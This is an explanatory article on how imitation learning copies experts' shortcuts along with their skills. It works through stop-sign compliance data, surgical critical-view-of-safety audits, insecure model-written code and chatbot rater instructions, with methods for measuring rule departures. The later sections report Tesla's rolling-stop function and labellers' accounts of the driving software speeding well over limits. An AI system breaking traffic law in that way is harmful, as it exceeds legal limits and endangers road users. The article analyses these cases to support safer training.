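# Training AI on expert demonstrations when the experts break their own written safety standards

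## Why copying experts also copies their shortcuts

Imitation learning trains an AI system to do a task by having it reproduce recorded examples of someone doing it. Engineers use it when a skill is easier to show than to describe. The paper *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes it as the standard approach for cars in which one learned model handles everything from camera image to planned path. Language models start out in much the same way. Developers train them to match the probabilities of human-written text, which *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) treats as mimicry of human behaviour.

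People who are good at their work also skip some of its rules. Drivers roll through stop signs, surgeons leave out a recommended check of the anatomy, programmers publish insecure code, and people paid to rate chatbot answers stray from their instructions. A system that learns from recordings of such people picks up their shortcuts along with their skills, and it reproduces the shortcuts more closely as it gets better at copying.

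Two standards apply to the same work. The written standard is a rule that a profession, a regulator or a developer has set for how to do it. Common practice is what practitioners usually do, as it appears in the data. A departure is an action that does not meet the written standard, and the term does not imply blame. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, by the psychologist James Reason, describes British railway shunters whose rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. Some couplings were too short to fasten at any other moment, so shunters stood there anyway, and each year some of them were killed between the buffers. Standing there was a departure, whether the fault lay with the workers or with the rule.

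### Demonstrations, policies and rewards

A demonstration is a recorded example of the task that pairs each situation with the action the demonstrator took. In driving, for example, it pairs the camera view and the car's speed with the driver's steering and braking. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), lists other possible sources of demonstrations besides a human expert, including existing control programs, historical data and mixtures of several experts.

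Training produces a policy, which maps situations to actions. A policy can assign a single action to each situation or spread probability over several actions. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s.

Reinforcement learning is the main alternative to imitation. The system tries actions without being shown the right one, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to raise the total reward over time. The total matters more than the next reward, since braking now may lose a second but prevent a crash. Gammelli and colleagues prefer demonstrations partly because rewards are hard to design, and a system can exploit the flaws in a bad one. Trial and error with a real robot can also be expensive or dangerous.

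Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer a reward, meaning the goals that would explain what people did, and then trains a policy on it. The textbook's example is a driver crossing a city quickly. A system that copies the driver's actions learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has little basis for choosing at a junction the driver never visited. A system that infers goals might learn to prefer roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which becomes a serious limit when the demonstrators cut corners.

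### The behaviour-cloning objective

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. It treats each demonstration as an exam question with a model answer: the situation is the question, and whatever the expert did is correct. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the assumption openly, that the expert acts optimally. Training then searches for the policy

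$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n),$$

which is the form in *Composite Gaussian Processes Flows for Learning Discontinuous Multimodal Policies* (2025). For each of the N recorded pairs, take the probability that the policy gives to the action the expert really took, take its logarithm, and add up the results. The best policy has the highest sum. No term in the formula refers to a rule. Every pair has the same weight, as *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out, and maximising the sum amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the human's policy and the robot's.

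An invented data set makes the consequence easy to calculate. An all-way stop is a junction with a stop sign on every approach, and the written standard requires a full stop from every driver, whether or not anyone else is there. Suppose a fleet of cars records 100,000 approaches to such junctions. Each approach is an opportunity, meaning a situation in which the rule applies, and compliance is the share of opportunities in which the driver met the rule. A checker (a program, model or human reviewer that decides whether an action met a rule) sorts them like this:

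| Situation | Approaches | Full stops | Departures | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross traffic | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 75% |
| Empty junction | 80,000 | 8,000 | 72,000 | 10% |
| All | 100,000 | 23,000 | 77,000 | 23% |

Take the empty junctions, and let p be the probability that the policy gives to a full stop there. Each of the 8,000 full stops adds log p to the sum, and each of the 72,000 rolls adds log(1 − p). Training therefore looks for the p that maximises

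$$8{,}000 \log p + 72{,}000 \log (1-p).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives 8,000/p = 72,000/(1 − p), so p = 0.1. A perfect imitator therefore stops fully at one in ten empty junctions. The same calculation gives p = 0.75 for junctions with cross traffic.

By this measure, a policy that obeys the law scores badly. In natural logarithms, the average penalty per empty junction is about 0.33 for the policy that stops 10% of the time and about 4.15 for a policy that stops 99% of the time. The penalty is infinite for a policy that always stops, because it gives zero probability to driving through without stopping, which happened 72,000 times.

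More data of the same kind does not change this. If the approaches are independent, 80,000 of them are already enough to estimate p to within about a tenth of a percentage point (one standard error). Ten times as many would reduce that error to about 0.03 of a point, but p would still be around 10%. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, gives the general version, which is that if the model is flexible enough and training succeeds completely, the best policy is the demonstrator's own distribution of actions in each situation. This holds even with the true distribution of demonstrations in place of a finite sample.

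"Situation" has to mean what the policy's inputs contain. Yu points out that when the demonstrator acted on information missing from the inputs, the policy learns only how people behave given the inputs it has. If the recordings left out cross traffic, for example, the imitator would come to a full stop 23% of the time everywhere, far less often than the human drivers did when another car was coming.

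Most research on imitation concerns the ways models fail to copy experts perfectly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, separates three causes. A model may fit the recorded actions poorly. It may average distinct strategies. For example, if the rolling drivers cross the line at 5 mph, a model trained to output a single speed with the least squared error settles on 4.5 mph at empty junctions, a speed no driver chose. Small errors may also lead the system into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Copied shortcuts are a separate problem that remains after an engineer has fixed all three.

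DAgger, which Gammelli and colleagues describe, is the usual remedy for situations missing from the training data. The robot acts on its own policy, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the robot trains again on the enlarged dataset. This fills the gaps in coverage, but it can still teach the robot the expert's shortcuts. An expert who answers with what they would really do at an empty junction will, nine times in ten, choose to roll through rather than stop.

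When a model trained on driving logs misses stops, it may not have copied the mistake from the drivers. Most frames in the logs show a car keeping its lane at a nearly constant speed, and *RedLight-VLA* lists rule-governed events among the rare ones. If every frame has equal weight in training, a model can score well overall while learning the behaviour at stop lines badly.

### Error, lack of skill and corner-cutting

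Copying can remove a fault or preserve it, depending on what caused the fault. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, distinguishes three kinds: slips and lapses, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step; mistakes, often made by people who don't know the right way to do the task; and violations, which are deliberate but usually well-meant. In training, these correspond roughly to random error, lack of skill and corner-cutting.

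Random errors in demonstrations are relatively harmless because they can cancel out. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) models an imperfect demonstration as a = a* + ε, the ideal action plus an error that varies from one recording to the next. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, their average is zero. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess. They trained models on games by human players below a chosen rating, then had each model play its most probable move almost every time, which works as a majority vote among the players. Models trained only on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. Different players rarely make the same blunder, so blunders are outvoted. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the vote is necessary in their setting, because a policy that samples actions in the learned proportions never outscores its best expert.

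Errors caused by lack of skill cancel out across experts only when different experts make different errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who each knew about 20% of a set of invented facts and were wrong about the rest. A language model trained on their combined writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. But the simulation drew each expert's errors independently, and the paper notes that real non-experts often share misconceptions. If everyone in a trade learned the same wrong method, the model's most probable answer would be that method.

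When experts cut corners, they deviate from the standard in a consistent direction, toward less effort. Reason defines corner-cutting as "following the path of least effort between two task-related points" and compares it to the muddy tracks across a city park, which form because walkers independently take the same shortest route. Clumsy procedures encourage it, as do workplaces that rarely punish violations or reward compliance. So in the notation above, the average of ε is no longer zero and varies with the situation.

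Taking a majority vote lowers total compliance in the invented example from 23% to 20%. The drivers roll through empty junctions 90% of the time, so an imitator that always takes the most probable action never stops there. With cross traffic, the drivers make a full stop 75% of the time, so the same imitator always stops. It therefore complies more often than the drivers at busy junctions and less often at empty ones.

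Removing reckless people from the data would not help much. *Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a review of human factors in surgery, describes violations as very common in all safety-critical industries and almost always well intended, arising from experience or from a workaround that the job needed. An imitator may also break rules less safely than the expert does. According to Reason, breaking a rule need not hurt anyone; the deaths come from errors made while breaking it. A driver who rolls through a junction has usually glanced both ways. A model trained on that driver may copy the roll but look less carefully, and then the human's safety record is a poor guide to the model's.

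A single recording seldom shows which kind of fault the driver committed. The driver may have missed the sign, never learned the rule, or seen an empty road and carried on, and HSE warns that people often take mistakes from poor training for violations. Patterns across many recordings are more informative. Drivers who stop at 75% of busy junctions evidently notice the sign and are able to stop, so the drop to 10% at quiet junctions looks like choice, unless different people use the two kinds of junction. Some of the stops at busy junctions are presumably only to wait for another car, which is a reason not to read the 75% as respect for the rule.

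### What each source leaves out

Training only on the written rule would leave out details that the demonstrations contain. "Come to a full stop" doesn't specify when to start braking, how hard to brake, or how to read the driver opposite who has stopped and is hesitating. Reason observes that people can't control the details of skilled habits through words, or even recall them, and that there is no point in writing a procedure to tell a tradesperson how to use a screwdriver.

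Medical teaching gives a rough measure of how much experts leave out when they explain a procedure. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts filmed teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck. Against a reference list of 46 steps, they left out 71% of the knowledge steps, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and they explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In separate interviews, structured prompting raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%, which still left out a third of the procedure. Three people teaching aloud are weak evidence about written standards in general, and a committee with time to revise should leave out less.

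Behaviour has the opposite gap because it leaves out what people know they should do. The *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) surveyed 2,699 American drivers. Of these, 93% called texting or emailing at the wheel very or extremely dangerous, and 28% said they texted while driving. At least 21% must therefore be in both groups, doing something they rate as dangerous. A recording of their driving would show the texting but not that they consider it dangerous.

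The skill and the shortcut also appear in the same recordings. In *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tavassoli, Cymbalist and colleagues (2019) measured how people in Los Angeles slow down, pause and pull away at stop signs, which is the detail the rule lacks. On the same approaches, many of the drivers made clear "California rolls", the local name for not quite stopping. Tavassoli and colleagues suggest using such data to make automated cars drive more like people, partly so that they avoid being hit from behind. An engineer who wants the braking curve but not the roll has to use the written standard to tell them apart.

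The first step is to measure how often experts depart from the written standard, per opportunity and by situation. The second is to decide which standard should govern in each situation, since some departures have good reasons. The third is to choose how to combine the written standard with the demonstrations, whether by inferring goals, changing the demonstrations, adding the rule to training or limiting the system while it runs. The last is to test the result in situations where the written standard and common practice call for different actions.

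## Measuring the gap between the written standard and practice

The measurement takes five steps. An engineer rewrites the rule as a condition that a checker can test, finds every point in the recordings where the rule applies, and runs the checker on each one. People then review a sample by hand to learn how often the checker is wrong, and the engineer reports corrected rates for each kind of situation. Choices made in these steps can change the measured rates by tens of percentage points.

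### From a rule to a count

A stop sign requires a car to stop moving. Recorded speeds are slightly noisy and arrive at intervals, so the checker needs a threshold speed below which a car counts as stopped, and often a minimum duration too. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) uses 0.5 metres per second (about 1.1 mph) and half a second. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes a crossing as a roll-through if the car's speed never drops below the threshold. The paper also gives a reason to measure rolling stops separately from a common score for driving models, the distance between the planned path and the path a human drove. A rolling stop can do better on that score than a proper stop that comes slightly late.

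The measured rate of full stops depends heavily on the speed below which a car counts as stopped. The Federal Highway Administration's *Leveraging the Second Strategic Highway Research Program Naturalistic Driving Study* (2017) used speed records from 396 crossings of four rural junctions in Pennsylvania. Drivers reached 0 mph in 49.7% of them, dropped below 3 mph in 65.9%, and dropped below 6 mph in 82.3%. So about a third of the crossings count as either stops or departures depending on the threshold. A threshold of 0 mph matches the law, but a small sensor error can then make a full stop count as a departure. A threshold of 6 mph avoids this, but 6 mph is a jogging pace. Storing each car's lowest speed as well as the verdict is worthwhile because analysts can then change the threshold without processing the recordings again.

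The next step is to decide which recordings show an opportunity to follow or break the rule. The Federal Highway Administration's contractor began with 735 crossings of seven junctions. In 274 of them, the driver was already on the main road, which had no stop sign. Counting those drivers as either compliant or non-compliant would have distorted the compliance rate. The analysts also dropped three junctions with very few crossings and some incomplete recordings.

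Totals that mix several rules have the same defect. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* (2026) reports a survey that the cycling charity ran with Obvio, which sells traffic cameras. The cameras and software found violations by about 16% of some 49,000 vehicles. At stop signs, 44.5% of vehicles did not stop properly, but the rate of red-light violations was 1.7%. The 16% depends on how many junctions of each type the survey filmed, so it would be a poor guide to how a model trained on those drivers would behave at either type.

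### Stop signs with and without cross traffic

The clearest comparison is in Massey University's *Stop sign behaviour causes concern* (2018), for which two researchers filmed more than 2,000 approaches to one New Zealand junction and separated the drivers who faced conflicting traffic from those who did not. The Pennsylvania recordings show the same pattern in speeds. Drivers with neither cross traffic nor a queue slowed to a median of 4 mph, and drivers with both slowed to a median of zero. That sample is lopsided, though, since one of the 31 drivers made 130 of the 411 crossings.

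Other studies pool all traffic conditions or look only at empty junctions. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of driving and type 1 diabetes, used a human reviewer to classify 3,004 video clips. *Stop Sign Compliance*, a roundup on an Arizona cycling-law website, lists older studies in which between 1% and 24% of drivers stopped when no traffic forced them to. The lowest figure is John Trinkaus's, from four residential T-junctions. In August 2023 Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driver-assistance software, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data Tesla had analysed. The remark, reported by Kothari (2023) in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, did not include a method.

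| Source | Situation | Share that stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Massey University | One junction, conflicting traffic | 68% |
| Massey University | Same junction, no conflicting traffic | 17% |
| Bicycle Colorado | 37 stop signs, all traffic | 55.5% |
| Federal Highway Administration | Four rural junctions, all traffic, 0 mph | 49.7% |
| *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* | Stop signs on participants' routes, all traffic | 38% |
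| Trinkaus, in *Stop Sign Compliance* | Four residential T-junctions, no conflicting traffic | 1% |
| Elluswamy, in Kothari | Not stated | 0.5% |

Traffic alone could explain much of the spread. If drivers everywhere behaved like those in New Zealand, a site where a quarter of approaches met conflicting traffic would record 30% full stops, and a site where three quarters did would record 55%, almost exactly the Colorado figure. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study* describes half-hour recordings at sites chosen because they had enough traffic and residents had raised safety concerns. Choosing sites this way could raise or lower the rate of full stops, since traffic makes people stop but the safety concerns may be about people who don't. The published account gives no speed threshold, and Obvio has a commercial interest in a high count of violations, so the 44.5% is best read as a rough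 figure for those 37 signs.

No mixture of 17% and 68% comes close to 0.5%. Tesla may have counted a stop only if the car stayed at exactly zero speed for some time behind the line. A driver who creeps forward to see past a hedge and stops there would fail that test. The sites may also have been unusual. Trinkaus chose junctions where the signs were meant to discourage speeding and through traffic, and over 17 years he saw full stops fall from about 37% to 1%. Or the remark may have been imprecise. It is decent evidence that full stops, as Tesla defined them, were rare in its recordings, which was the problem the company faced when it had to train its software to stop anyway. But the figure can't be compared with the other rows.

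Definitions also differ in the older work. One study in the roundup, by Stuart McKelvie, counted a stop only if the car stood still for two seconds, which is stricter than the law. An engineer who wants to know what a model will learn from a particular set of recordings therefore has little choice but to measure them.

A pass-or-fail score also omits what the driver did instead of stopping. Before reaching their lowest speed, Pennsylvania drivers who rolled through spent 74.5% of their glance time looking along the crossing road, compared with 39.2% for drivers who stopped completely. The drivers who rolled through looked earlier, which is the part of the habit an imitator may fail to copy. The glance data are approximate because analysts inferred them from video of drivers' faces, and some drivers wore sunglasses.

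Asking the drivers would not have been a reliable substitute for measuring their behavior. Those who said they never or rarely rolled through stop signs were no less likely to do it than those who admitted to it. This is weak evidence on its own because there were so few drivers, but surgery offers a much better test of self-reported compliance.

### The critical view of safety

To remove a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, a surgeon cuts the small duct and the artery that connect it to the rest of the body. The main bile duct, which drains the liver, runs close by and can look like the smaller duct. Surgeons rarely cut the main duct by mistake, but the injury can need complex repair. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 252 such injuries, in which 97% came from mistaking one duct for the other and 3% from poor technical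 skill.

The critical view of safety is the check meant to prevent this. Before cutting anything, the surgeon must clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver, free the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and see only two structures entering the gallbladder. Steven Strasberg and colleagues described the check in 1995, and joint guidelines from several surgical societies now recommend it. It is fairly easy to turn into a testable condition. *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* (Grüter, Daams and colleagues, 2024) scores each of the three requirements 0, 1 or 2 and treats a total of 5 or 6 as satisfactory.

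Video audits found that surgeons achieved the view in only 9% to 16% of operations, according to Mascagni and colleagues. The 9% comes from 1,051 videos of operations by 31 surgeons. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, found a similar rate in a video competition they ran in Sichuan. The competition drew 124 surgeons, who entered 169 operations, presumably good ones. Software scored the videos and three experts corrected its output. Jin and colleagues excluded nine operations in which the surgeon had judged the anatomy too difficult and gone straight to a safer alternative procedure. Surgeons achieved the view in 24 of the remaining 160 operations, or 15%.

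The competition also included a questionnaire, which 105 surgeons answered properly. About 81% recognised the basic idea of the critical view, but only about 5% could identify its three requirements without a mistake. About 77% said they routinely checked for the two structures, 35% that they cleared the triangle, and 26% that they freed the lower gallbladder. The requirements ranked in the same order in the videos, receiving full marks in 53%, 21% and 16% of operations. Much of this gap therefore looks like missing knowledge, whereas the gap at stop signs looks more like choice. The distinction matters little when training a system to imitate experts, because a majority vote preserves shared gaps in knowledge as readily as shared shortcuts.

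*AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) tested whether the reports surgeons write after each operation could be used in place of video. Three expert surgeons watched video of 279 operations at a hospital in Tel Aviv and decided by majority whether the surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety. They found it in 74.2% of operations, while the operating surgeons reported it in 92.5%. Of the 72 operations in which the experts thought the surgeon had not achieved the view, the surgeon reported success in 59. Dayan and colleagues suggest that surgeons write from memory, often on templates that assume success, and with possible lawsuits in mind.

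The 74.2% is far above the 9% to 16% found in the other audits. An earlier campaign at the hospital, which used an AI system that reviews surgical video, had already raised the rate from 39.2% to 69.2% in three months, so these were not typical surgeons. The reviewers may also have been more lenient. Experts disagree about the view more than its definition suggests. The three experts in Tel Aviv were unanimous in about 75% of operations. In the Dutch study by Grüter and colleagues, a surgeon and a trainee each scored the same 283 videos and agreed on pass or fail in 71%. The surgeons passed 53% and the trainees 45%, so an eight-point difference between two hospitals could come entirely from who scored the videos.

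Labels on public videos are no more reliable than operative reports. *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?* (Manatakis, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2021) covers the 30 most-viewed YouTube operations whose uploaders claimed a satisfactory critical view of safety. Three consultants rejected that claim for nine of them. Someone who built a training set by searching for "critical view of safety" would start with about 30% of the supposedly correct examples wrong.

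### Correcting for the checker's errors

Having three surgeons watch every recording is impractical at scale, so software usually does the checking. Sensitivity and specificity describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of compliant actions that the software passes, and specificity is the share of departures from the standard that it flags.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 operations, 12% meet the standard, which is in the range of the video audits, and the checker has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

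| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the standard | 960 | 240 | 1,200 |
| Does not meet it | 880 | 7,920 | 8,800 |
| Total | 1,840 | 8,160 | 10,000 |

The checker gives the right verdict on 89% of operations, but only 960 of the 1,840 it passes (52%) comply. Departures outnumber compliant operations by more than seven to one, so even a 10% error rate among them produces nearly as many false passes as true ones. When compliance is rare, effort should go into raising specificity. Raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the false passes from 880 to 88, which makes 92% of passes correct. Raising sensitivity to 99% instead makes only 57% correct.

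The observed pass rate of 18.4% overstates the true rate by half, but an engineer who knows the two error rates can undo this. Let p be the true rate of compliance, q the observed pass rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Passes come from compliant actions that the checker recognises and departures that it misses:

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.184 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.084}{0.70} = 0.12.$$

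Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It recovers the overall rate but doesn't show which operations were bad, so training on the passes still means training on the 880 bad operations along with the 960 good ones.

The denominator measures how informative the checker is. In the Tel Aviv study, the AI system had a sensitivity of 69.6% and a specificity of 86.1%, which gives a denominator of 0.56. The operative reports had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 10.6%, which gives a denominator of about 0.10, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. Overall agreement is a bad way to choose a checker, because it was the same for both sources: each agreed with the experts in 73.8% of operations. The reports matched the experts that often because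 they recorded success nearly every time in a hospital where success was common.

The share of passes that are correct also varies from place to place, even if the checker's two error rates stay fixed. In Tel Aviv, 93.5% of the AI system's passes were correct. At a hospital where only 12% of operations met the standard, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would be correct in about 41% of its passes. If an engineer relied on the Tel Aviv figure and used the system to pick good examples from ordinary surgical video, most of the operations it picked would not meet the standard.

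All of these estimates depend on the hand-reviewed sample, and reviewers who draw equal numbers of passed and failed operations should weight each group by its share of all operations. Suppose they check 100 operations that the checker passed and 100 that it failed. In the example above, they would find about 52 good operations in the first group and 3 in the second. The checker's true sensitivity is 80%, but the unweighted counts would put it at 95% (52 of 55), because they ignore that the checker failed more than four times as many operations as it passed. Weighting also gives the compliance rate directly, since 52.2% of the 18.4% that passed plus 2.9% of the 81.6% that failed is again 12%.

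Weighting is also more precise when the reviewed sample comes from the same recordings. With 500 operations drawn at random, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Estimating sensitivity and specificity from those 500 and using them in the formula gives a standard error of about 2.1 points, mostly because of uncertainty about specificity. The formula is more useful when the error rates come from an earlier study, provided they still hold. A corrected rate below zero is a sign that the earlier error rates no longer hold.

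A checker's sensitivity and specificity may also differ between situations within one set of recordings. For a checker that only answers yes or no, the area under the curve, a standard measure, is the average of the two. The Tel Aviv system scored 0.87 on that measure in operations with mild disease and 0.76 in those with severe disease. If an engineer applied one correction to both, some of the apparent difference in surgeons' behavior could come from a difference in the software's accuracy. Each situation reported separately needs its own reviewed sample, and the expense is a good reason to choose the situations carefully.

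### Insecure code

Violations of security rules are easier to count when each task tests one rule. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) used 108 programming tasks, each designed around one entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered each task ten times, with instructions to criticise and improve its own code. One reviewer read all 1,080 answers and a second read a tenth of them, with near-perfect agreement. They found the targeted weakness in 39% of the answers.

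That rate is per opportunity and counts only the weakness each task was about. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) counts a snippet as vulnerable if it contains any weakness. Using 81 snippets from each of seven tools, it reports a rate of 73% for one tool and 85% to 90% for the other six. Different tools and tasks account for some of the difference between 39% and 90%, but the broader definition would raise the figure even for identical code.

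Firouzi and Ghafari then ran two widely used security scanners over the same answers. Semgrep flagged 40% as insecure, close to the true figure of about 39%, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Of every 100 answers, it caught about 21 of the 39 insecure ones, missed 18, and raised 19 false alarms. If only 10% of answers were insecure, Semgrep would flag about 34% at the same error rates. CodeQL flagged 20% and missed about two thirds of the insecure answers, so a study that relied on it alone would report about half the true rate.

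*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, describes BaxBench, a benchmark that runs working exploits against web applications written by models. The exploits succeed on around half of the programs that work correctly. A successful exploit is strong evidence that the code is insecure, but a program that withstands these exploits may still have other vulnerabilities, so the true share of insecure programs is probably higher. The review also covers SusVibes, a benchmark of coding agents in which most of the working solutions were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

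These rates are for models. The evidence on human programmers is mostly comparative, partly because an ordinary code repository doesn't list the places where each rule applied. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison, found high-severity vulnerabilities more common in the AI-generated code, and *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes recent studies as consistently finding more security problems in model-written code than in human baselines.

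The unit of counting can skew comparisons between models and human developers. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that functions written by models have roughly half as many lines as those written by humans. If both made one mistake per thousand lines, the models would appear twice as safe per function. The choice of test cases can also skew the comparison. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment that put GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, into situations where a human developer had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot repeated the flaw more often than it wrote the corrected version. It still failed less often than the developers, but they had failed every time because the researchers chose only cases where they had.

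If models really do write less secure code than people, copying is only part of the reason, since a perfect imitator would match its sources. The human code in these comparisons may also have been reviewed and repaired, while much of the training data had not. To settle that, researchers would have to count security flaws per opportunity in the training data itself, using a better checker than either scanner.

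### Ratings of chatbot answers

There is less evidence about this gap for chat models. A developer writes instructions for judging answers, pays raters to choose the better of two answers, and trains the model on their choices. Agreement between raters is easy to compute, but it doesn't show whether they followed the instructions.

Suppose the instructions tell raters to ignore length, and a batch contains 1,000 pairs of answers. By the written criteria, the longer answer is better in 800 pairs and the shorter one is better in 200. Two raters who always pick the longer answer agree with each other on every pair, and each chooses correctly 80% of the time. Yet both break the length rule in all 200 pairs where following it would change their choice, and those are the pairs from which a model learns whether length should count.

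The opportunities for a rule are therefore the pairs in which following it would change the choice. To find them, a developer needs several people to judge each pair slowly, with the instructions in front of them, much as the surgeons in Tel Aviv watched every operation. The developer can then compare the ordinary ratings with these reference verdicts, one rule at a time. Where the slow reviewers disagree, as the surgeons did on a quarter of the operations, the instruction may be too vague to test, and counting the ordinary raters' choices as departures would blame the raters for a fault in the instruction.

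## Deciding which standard the system should meet

Once an engineer knows how often drivers roll through empty junctions, someone has to decide whether the car should do the same. They should decide before training, because every method of combining rules with recordings depends on which behaviour is wanted. An engineer can't replace a recorded action with a better one without knowing which action is better, or add a reward for obeying rules without knowing which rules to include. Putting the decision off amounts to choosing common practice, since plain behaviour cloning reproduces the recorded mix of obeying and breaking the rules.

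### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla made the choice explicitly. On 20 October 2020 it sent new software to a small group of customers who were testing Full Self-Driving (Beta), its driver-assistance system. The release included a "rolling stop" function that let a car pass through an all-way stop without stopping. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

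- the driver had switched the function on;
- the junction was an all-way stop;
- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- the car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either;
- visibility on the approach was sufficient;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. The conditions roughly match the situations in which people roll instead of stopping, and the speed ceiling is a little above the speed the Pennsylvania drivers typically slowed to at quiet junctions.

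Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the function by saying that "there were no safety issues". He wrote that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. Drivers also had to opt in to a mode called "Assertive". Insurance Journal reported that NHTSA replied that federal law bars manufacturers from selling vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable risks, including "intentional design choices that are unsafe". The function also appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop. NHTSA warned in its letter to Tesla, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), that failing to stop can increase the risk of a crash.

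Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. A software update disabled the "rolling stop" function. Tesla's customer page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, calls the recall proactive, although Tesla decided on it the day after the second meeting.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The function existed for 15 months, but only a few thousand cars had the beta software until the last four, when the number grew to nearly 60,000. The recall report gives no count of rolling stops. If a fleet makes n independent rolling stops without a crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the usual 95% upper limit), so even after a million without a crash, the rate could be about three per million. Two of the conditions also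 depended on the car detecting other road users. A full stop gives the car and its supervisor a little longer to notice a cyclist they had missed. The function removed that extra time whenever the software classed a junction as empty, even if the software was wrong.

So neither side had shown what the risk was. NHTSA treated the written rule as the default and left the company to justify departing from it, which seems right when compliance adds a few seconds.

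A company can also set the standard less openly, by choosing which faults to correct. In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla data labellers, who had marked good and bad driving in video from customers' cars so that engineers could improve the software. Five of them said clips regularly showed speeding, and engineers and others higher up treated it as a low-priority problem. One described cars regularly exceeding speed limits by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode. Another described a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

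Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its questions. Labellers saw only the clips that managers assigned to them, so their accounts can't show how often the software sped, or whether it learned to speed from human drivers or did so because of a mode's settings. The accounts are better evidence about Tesla's priorities. If speeding goes uncorrected for long enough, it becomes the standard that the system meets, without anyone having to write it down or approve it.

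### The case for the written standard

Between 2018 and 2019 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, asked whether automated cars should ever exceed a speed limit, mount the pavement or edge through a crowd. According to the analysis published by the Scottish Law Commission, about 60 of the 123 people and organisations that answered the speeding question thought automated cars should never exceed the limit.

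The best argument against programming cars to speed concerned accountability. A person who speeds makes one decision on one occasion, whereas a company that programs a car to speed has had plenty of time to think and is setting a policy. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety found it hard to see how such a manufacturer could escape liability after a crash. British police guidance tolerates speeds up to 10% plus 2 mph over the limit, but prosecutors pointed out that this guidance governs enforcement and does not permit speeding. The transport researcher Phil Goodwin added that tolerances exist to cover inaccurate old speedometers and brief human inattention, neither of which justifies giving a computer the same tolerance. Transport Systems Catapult, a research centre, expected manufacturers to compete until the tolerance became the new limit. In a 30 mph zone that would be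 35 mph, at which a car carries 36% more kinetic energy than at 30.

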